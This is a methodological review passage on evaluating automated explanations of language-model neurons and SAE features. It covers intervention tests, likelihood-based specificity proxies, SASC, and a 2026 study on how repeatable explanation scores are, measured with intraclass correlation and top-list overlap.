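A probe on sixteen random neurons predicts the concept better than one neuron whose explanation names it. Information about the concept seems to be spread widely through the layer, so a successful probe is little evidence of whether any one neuron is specific to it.

Their intervention test checks whether the model uses the neurons as the explanations suggest. For example, to test whether some neurons represent years, the researchers run the model on "The year after 2000 is" and save those neurons' activations. They then insert the saved activations while running the model on "The year after 2023 is". If the neurons represent the year, the model should answer 2001 instead of 2024. Other tasks involved converting units, comparing numbers, choosing verb tenses and naming capitals.

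Huang and colleagues selected neurons for each task by the score of an explanation that named the concept, at random, or by how strongly the neuron's activation correlated with the concept's tokens. Neurons chosen by explanation score changed the output about as often as random ones, except on numbers, where they did somewhat better. Neurons chosen by correlation changed the output far more often. In the first layer, the 20% with the highest correlations accounted for 80% of the effect. They found no task in which changing a single neuron was enough.

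A neuron can be specific and still fail this test, because other neurons may carry the same information. The comparison between selection methods is more useful here. Selecting by correlation favours neurons that are active on the concept's tokens and inactive on others, which is close to measuring specificity directly. Correlation had the advantage of using the test inputs themselves, and it avoided the errors an explainer and a simulator can introduce.

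### Measuring activations against the concept

Bricken and colleagues measured specificity directly by comparing a feature's activations with a likelihood-based proxy for the concept. The proxy compares how probable a piece of text is in one kind of writing with how probable it is in text generally. For example, suppose a token makes up 2% of Arabic text and never occurs elsewhere. Arabic script is 0.13% of the training tokens, so the token makes up 0.0026% of the corpus. It is about 770 times as common in Arabic text as in the corpus overall, and the natural logarithm of that ratio is 6.6. A digit that is equally common in both has a ratio of 1 and a logarithm of 0, so it doesn't indicate whether the text is Arabic.

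A researcher can compute the proxy for every token in a large corpus without using a language model as judge. They can then count weak firings and measure specificity at any threshold, on text where the concept appears at its natural frequency. The method suits concepts with a distinctive vocabulary, such as text in a particular script, but it would work badly for sarcasm, which uses the same words as sincere writing. Even for suitable concepts, some apparent off-concept firings will be errors in the proxy, so a sample of them is worth reading.

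When no such proxy exists, a language model can write the test text. *Explaining black box text modules in natural language with language models* (Singh, Hsu and colleagues, 2023) does this with a method called SASC, which works for any system that takes in text and returns a number. A language model reads 30 short phrases drawn at random from the 50 that activate the system most and suggests five explanations. It then writes phrases related to an explanation, and SASC scores the explanation by comparing the system's average activation on those phrases with its average on unrelated ones.

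Singh and colleagues tested the method on 54 artificial systems with known correct explanations. The systems responded more strongly to phrases about their own concept than to phrases about the other systems' concepts. Text about other concepts is a convenient source of unrelated phrases, though some of it will be related closely enough to act as a hard negative.

A difference between averages can hide how specific a neuron is. Suppose two neurons each have an activation of 10 on every related phrase. On 100 unrelated phrases, one has an activation of 10 on five of them and 0 on the rest, while the other has an activation of 0.5 on all of them. The difference is 9.5 for both. If any activation above zero counts, the first neuron's specificity is 0.95 and the second's is 0. With a threshold of 1, the second neuron's specificity is 1.00. Reports of the difference should also give the share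 of unrelated phrases that activate the neuron and the threshold used.

Generated text has no stored activations, so the researcher has to run the model on it, including the beginning-of-sequence token if the model expects one. Generated phrases may also be more typical than real writing. A language model asked for text about weekdays will probably write about meetings on Monday, and it may never produce the unusual passage that would reveal the neuron firing on something other than weekdays.

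Generated text also usually contains the concept much more often than ordinary text does, so a researcher has to correct for this when calculating the share of firings on the concept, as with hard negatives.

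## Checking whether the score repeats

The checks so far all examine a single run of the measurement. Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (*Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, 2026) ran the measurement repeatedly to see whether the same features would get the same scores. For some scores, a feature's result in one run hardly predicted its result in the next.

### What changed between runs

Researchers scored SAE features from Pythia-160M and the Swiss multilingual model Apertus-8B by simulation, detection, fuzzing and purity. They changed one part of the procedure at a time.

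| Part changed | Versions |
|---|---|
| Corpus | The Pile, C4 (also general web text), Wikipedia, computer code from GitHub |
| Draw | Five random sets of ten excerpts from each feature's 100 top-activating ones |
| Explainer | Gemini Flash and GPT-4o-mini |
| Wording | The original explanation and three paraphrases |
| SAE architecture | Three designs trained on the same model |

The scorer was always Gemini Flash. Each corpus was a sample of 10,000 excerpts of 32 tokens.

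### The intraclass correlation

The intraclass correlation is the share of the variance in scores that comes from lasting differences between features. It is 1 if each feature gets the same score in every run, and about 0 if a feature's scores are no more alike than scores from different features. This example has three features, each scored on two draws.

| Feature | First draw | Second draw | Mean |
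|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.3 |

The simplest version compares two quantities. B is the variance of the features' means multiplied by the number of runs k, here 0.04 × 2 = 0.08. W is the average variance within a feature, here (0.02 + 0 + 0.02)/3 = 0.013. The intraclass correlation is then:

(B − W) / [B + (k − 1)W] = (0.08 − 0.013)/(0.08 + 0.013) = 0.71

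Van der Ben and colleagues treat values below 0.5 as poor and values of at least 0.75 as good. The table gives their results for changes in explainer and wording.

| Part changed | Model | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explainer | Pythia | 0.568 | 0.747 | 0.295 | 0.480 |
| Explainer | Apertus | 0.435 | 0.846 | 0.129 | 0.289 |
| Wording | Pythia | 0.860 | 0.824 | 0.240 | 0.650 |
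| Wording | Apertus | 0.930 | 0.926 | 0.267 | 0.849 |

Paraphrasing an explanation barely affects simulation or detection scores, so the scores seem to depend on its meaning. The test may be too easy, because Gemini Flash both wrote the paraphrases and scored them. When GPT-4o-mini wrote the paraphrases, the Pythia values were still good for simulation (0.797) and detection (0.868), but purity fell to 0.459.

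Changing the excerpts reduces repeatability far more. Across draws of excerpts, the intraclass correlation for simulation was −0.021 on Pythia and −0.049 on Apertus. Across corpora, it was 0.028 on Pythia.

Differences between the explanations are not the main reason the scores vary. For one Pythia feature, all five draws led to nearly the same explanation, about algebraic equations and variable assignments, but the simulation scores ranged from −0.177 to 0.729. The detection score was 0.650 every time. The agreement between explainers that Kim and colleagues measured therefore can't show whether a score will repeat.

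### Steady averages and changing lists

Researchers often use scores to choose the best-explained features for closer study. To test whether the same features rank highest when scoring is repeated, van der Ben and colleagues compare two lists of the top k features using the Jaccard index, which is the number of features on both lists divided by the number on at least one. They divide this index by the value expected by chance, k/(2N − k) for N features in total, and call the result the lift.

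Suppose two runs score 250 features and their top-ten lists share three features. The lists contain 17 different features, so the Jaccard index is 3/17 = 0.176. The chance value is 10/490 = 0.020, and the lift is 8.6. A lift of 1 means the lists overlap no more than random ones would.

Across draws, the top-ten lift for simulation was 0.82 on Pythia and 0.97 on Apertus, so whether a feature made the list was essentially luck. Paraphrasing left the lists mostly intact. For detection on Pythia, the lift was 42.9, meaning the lists shared nine of their ten features.

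The list of top-scoring features can change completely between runs while the average score stays the same. If four features score 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3 in one run and 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 in the next, both averages are 0.6, but the top two features in the first run are the bottom two in the second. Random errors in individual scores mostly cancel when averaged over a large sample. If the scores of 250 features each have a random error with a standard deviation of 0.3, the error in their average is only about 0.02. A steady average is therefore good evidence about the features as a group, but the score of any one feature could still be far off.

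The intraclass correlation and the lift can also disagree. When the explainer changed on Pythia, detection had an intraclass correlation of 0.747 but a top-ten lift of only 2.56, because the two lists shared only one feature. Ties are one likely reason. The detection scores that van der Ben and colleagues print for individual features are all multiples of 0.05, because the test has twenty equally weighted excerpts, ten activating and ten silent. With so few possible scores, many features must tie near the top, and the order in which the software happens to list them can decide which ones make the top ten.

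### Shifts shared by all features

Van der Ben and colleagues describe average scores as stable under most conditions. The draws are an exception for simulation and purity.

| Average score | Draw 1 | Draw 2 | Draw 3 | Draw 4 | Draw 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, Pythia | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.52 | 0.08 | −0.12 |
| Simulation, Apertus | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.46 | 0.09 | −0.13 |
| Purity, Pythia | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.49 | 0.39 | 0.30 |
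| Purity, Apertus | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.40 | 0.28 |

If the software had drawn excerpts independently for each feature, these averages should differ by only a few hundredths. Instead, the simulation averages vary by about 0.6, and the two models follow almost the same pattern even though their features are unrelated. Something in each draw raised or lowered nearly all the scores together. The software may have reused one random seed for every feature in a draw, which would pick excerpts at the same ranks each time.

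If every feature's score shifts by the same amount between draws, the intraclass correlation falls even though the features keep the same order. Suppose three features score 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2 on one draw and 0.6 less on another. The ranking is identical, but B and W are both 0.18, so the intraclass correlation is 0. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, call this simple version "invalid and misleading" when there is a systematic shift. They recommend also computing a version that ignores shifts (consistency) and one that counts them as disagreement (absolute agreement). If consistency is clearly higher than absolute agreement, the runs differ systematically.

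Van der Ben and colleagues used the simple version for draws. A rough correction for the shift, based on the averages and standard deviations they report, gives a consistency value of about 0.12 on Pythia and 0.04 on Apertus, so the consistency of the simulation scores is still low. Van der Ben and colleagues interpret their negative uncorrected values as rankings less consistent than chance. But with shifts this large, random rankings would give about −0.10 on Pythia, so the actual −0.021 is slightly better than chance.

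Two details of the experiment may make simulation look less repeatable than it usually is. The first is that each draw took ten excerpts from a feature's top 100, while the other experiments used the ten top-activating excerpts, which gave an average simulation score of 0.71 for Pythia on the Pile. Only 143 of the 258 active Pythia features had at least ten activating excerpts in the Pile sample. If the draws used the same sample, the pool for many features was either very small or mostly text on which the feature activated weakly or not at all.

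Van der Ben and colleagues also describe simulation as predicting an activation for every token, but with the prompt they print, the model would predict only one number per text. A correlation over 20 numbers is much noisier than one over the 640 tokens in OpenAI's procedure. If the true correlation is 0.5, the standard error is about 0.17 with 20 independent values and 0.03 with 640. Tokens in the same excerpt are not independent, so the advantage of using 640 tokens is smaller than these figures imply, but the top-and-random score could still be more repeatable than these results suggest.

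### Comparing SAE architectures

The paper's main conclusion is that the choice of procedure affects scores more than the SAE does. According to the main text, the draw accounts for 59% of the variance in simulation scores on Pythia and architecture for less than 7%. A table in the appendix gives 50% and 2%, which supports the same conclusion. The table's shares for corpus, draw, explainer, wording and architecture add up to about 100%, so the total apparently excludes differences between individual features.

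This is a serious problem when comparing scores from two papers. If one paper reports 0.5 and another 0.3, the gap could easily come from the excerpts. Scores can differ even when the set-ups look identical. Four of the Apertus experiments seem to use the same SAE, corpus, explainer and scorer, but their average simulation scores were 0.49, 0.51, 0.53 and 0.67. The experiment that scored 0.67 may have sampled different features.

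Within one study, the problem is smaller because a shared shift affects both sides of the comparison. Suppose two SAEs score 0.60 and 0.50 on one draw and 0.30 and 0.20 on another. Draw accounts for most of the variance, but the gap is 0.10 both times. The reliability of the comparison depends on whether the gap changes from draw to draw. Van der Ben and colleagues did not test this, since they compared the architectures with everything else fixed. They sensibly warn that a single corpus and draw can't support a comparison of architectures, but their variance shares don't prove it.

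The choice of metric also affects the comparison. On Pythia, a standard SAE averaged 0.756 on simulation, and a Matryoshka SAE, which has nested groups of features, averaged 0.602. Even if each average covered only 100 features, that gap would be about three standard errors. On fuzzing, the two were almost equal, at 0.545 and 0.546, and on detection the Matryoshka SAE was slightly ahead.

### When a low value is not measurement error

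A feature may really behave differently on another corpus. For example, one that fires on disease names in encyclopedia articles may have nothing similar to fire on in computer code. Van der Ben and colleagues acknowledge this, but point out that scores are also inconsistent between the Pile and C4, which are both general web text. They conclude that much of the variation is noise from sampling the corpus.

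That seems likely, but changing the corpus also changes the excerpts, so the experiment can't separate the two effects. One simple control would be to score the same features on two separate samples of the Pile. If those scores differed as much as the scores from the Pile and C4, sampling would be enough to explain the difference. Larger samples would also help, since each corpus here contained 320,000 tokens, about a twelfth of the 3.84 million that OpenAI used.

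Stable scores across corpora can also be misleading. One Apertus feature scored between 0.68 and 0.82 on simulation in all four corpora, but the explainer described it as headings and titles on the Pile, physical properties on C4, attributed statements on Wikipedia, and assembly code on GitHub. Each description scored well on the corpus it came from. A researcher who looked only at the scores would miss this pattern, which Bolukbasi and colleagues also found in BERT.

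The intraclass correlation also depends on how much the features' true scores differ. Suppose the random error in a score has a standard deviation of 0.05. If the standard deviation of the true scores is 0.15, the intraclass correlation is 0.90. If it is 0.03, the intraclass correlation is 0.26, although the measurement is equally precise in both cases.

This probably explains part of the poor result for fuzzing. Its average score was between 0.51 and 0.57 in every condition, barely above chance, so there was little difference between features to detect. Paulo and colleagues got a median of about 0.76 with their usual models. The two tests may differ in difficulty, because van der Ben and colleagues placed the incorrect marks inside activating excerpts, where the surrounding text gives the scorer less help. Their results give good reason not to rank features by this version of fuzzing, but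 they are weaker evidence against fuzzing in general.

A narrow range of scores can also hide good agreement between scorers. *C²R* (2026), a paper on a training method for SAEs, compares GPT-5-mini's judgments with those of three people on 30 features. The judgments matched 97.3% of the time, but the resulting scores had a correlation of only 0.74. Reporting the typical size of the change in a score along with the intraclass correlation would make such cases easier to recognise.

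### What the study leaves open

Van der Ben and colleagues used the same scorer throughout. *C²R* replaced GPT-5-mini with the larger GPT-5, and the new scores correlated above 0.81 with the originals for every SAE method tested. This agreement is encouraging, but both models come from OpenAI, and a scorer from another developer might agree less.

The samples are small, at 100 to 267 features per condition, and some estimates are very uncertain. For example, the 95% interval for fuzzing across explainers on Pythia runs from −0.13 to 0.65. The variance shares are approximate because the researchers did not run every combination of corpus, draw, explainer and architecture. They studied one layer in each model. The paper appeared in July 2026, and there seems to be no published replication or reply.

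All the results are for SAE features, so they may not apply to neurons. Neurons usually fire more often than SAE features, which makes it easier to find enough activating excerpts and might make scores steadier. But many neurons respond to several kinds of text, so different samples of excerpts may suggest different meanings and make scores less steady. A small repeat test on the neurons under study would be more useful than guessing which effect is larger.

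### A stability check

Van der Ben and colleagues propose a test of whether the score repeats. The researcher runs the evaluation several times, varying only one part of the procedure. They recommend starting with the draw, which takes little compute to repeat and often causes the most instability. On Pythia, their whole draw experiment took 5,970 calls to language models. A score passes if the intraclass correlation is at least 0.5 and the lift is at least 2. They describe passing as a minimum condition for a reliable comparison, not a guarantee that the score is valid.

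The lift threshold is too easy to pass with only two runs. If each run lists its top ten of 250 features, one shared feature gives a lift of 2.6, and two random lists share at least one feature about 34% of the time. Five runs give ten pairs of lists, and averaging over the pairs makes passing by chance less likely. The software should also use a new random seed for each feature, so that one random draw doesn't shift all the scores together.

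It makes sense to redraw the controls separately from the top-activating excerpts. If scores change when only the controls do, the test needs more controls, but there may be too few even if scores stay the same. In the first section's example, where a neuron fires outside its concept on 40 of 1,000 random excerpts, two independent sets of five controls would both miss those firings about 66% of the time. The score would then repeat well while overstating the neuron's specificity.

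Van der Ben and colleagues also list what every study should report, and their items are the first five rows below. A study of controls and excerpt length needs the other five rows too. The examples are invented.

| Item | What to report | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Corpus | Name, size and kind of text | The Pile, 10 million tokens, mixed web text |
| Activating excerpts | Number and method of selection | Ten at random from the top 100 |
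| Draws | Number of independent draws | Five, with a new seed for each feature |
| Explainer | Model and version | One fixed version for all neurons |
| Stability | Intraclass correlation, lift or both | 0.68 and 9.4 across draws |
| Ratio of top to control excerpts | Numbers used to explain and to score | 10:0 to explain, 10:50 to score |
| Source of controls | Random or hard negatives, and any filter | 40 random, 10 from neighbouring features, all silent |
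| Excerpt length | Tokens shown and tokens scored | 64 shown, 64 scored |
| Cropping rule | Position of the peak, and whether activations come from the full text | Random position, activations recorded before cropping |
| Scorer | Model, version and prompt | A different model family from the explainer |

Controls can't show whether a neuron fires outside the concept if they were kept only when the neuron was silent on them, and this filter is easy to overlook. Publishing each neuron's score from every run would let other researchers calculate the consistency value and check for shared shifts themselves.
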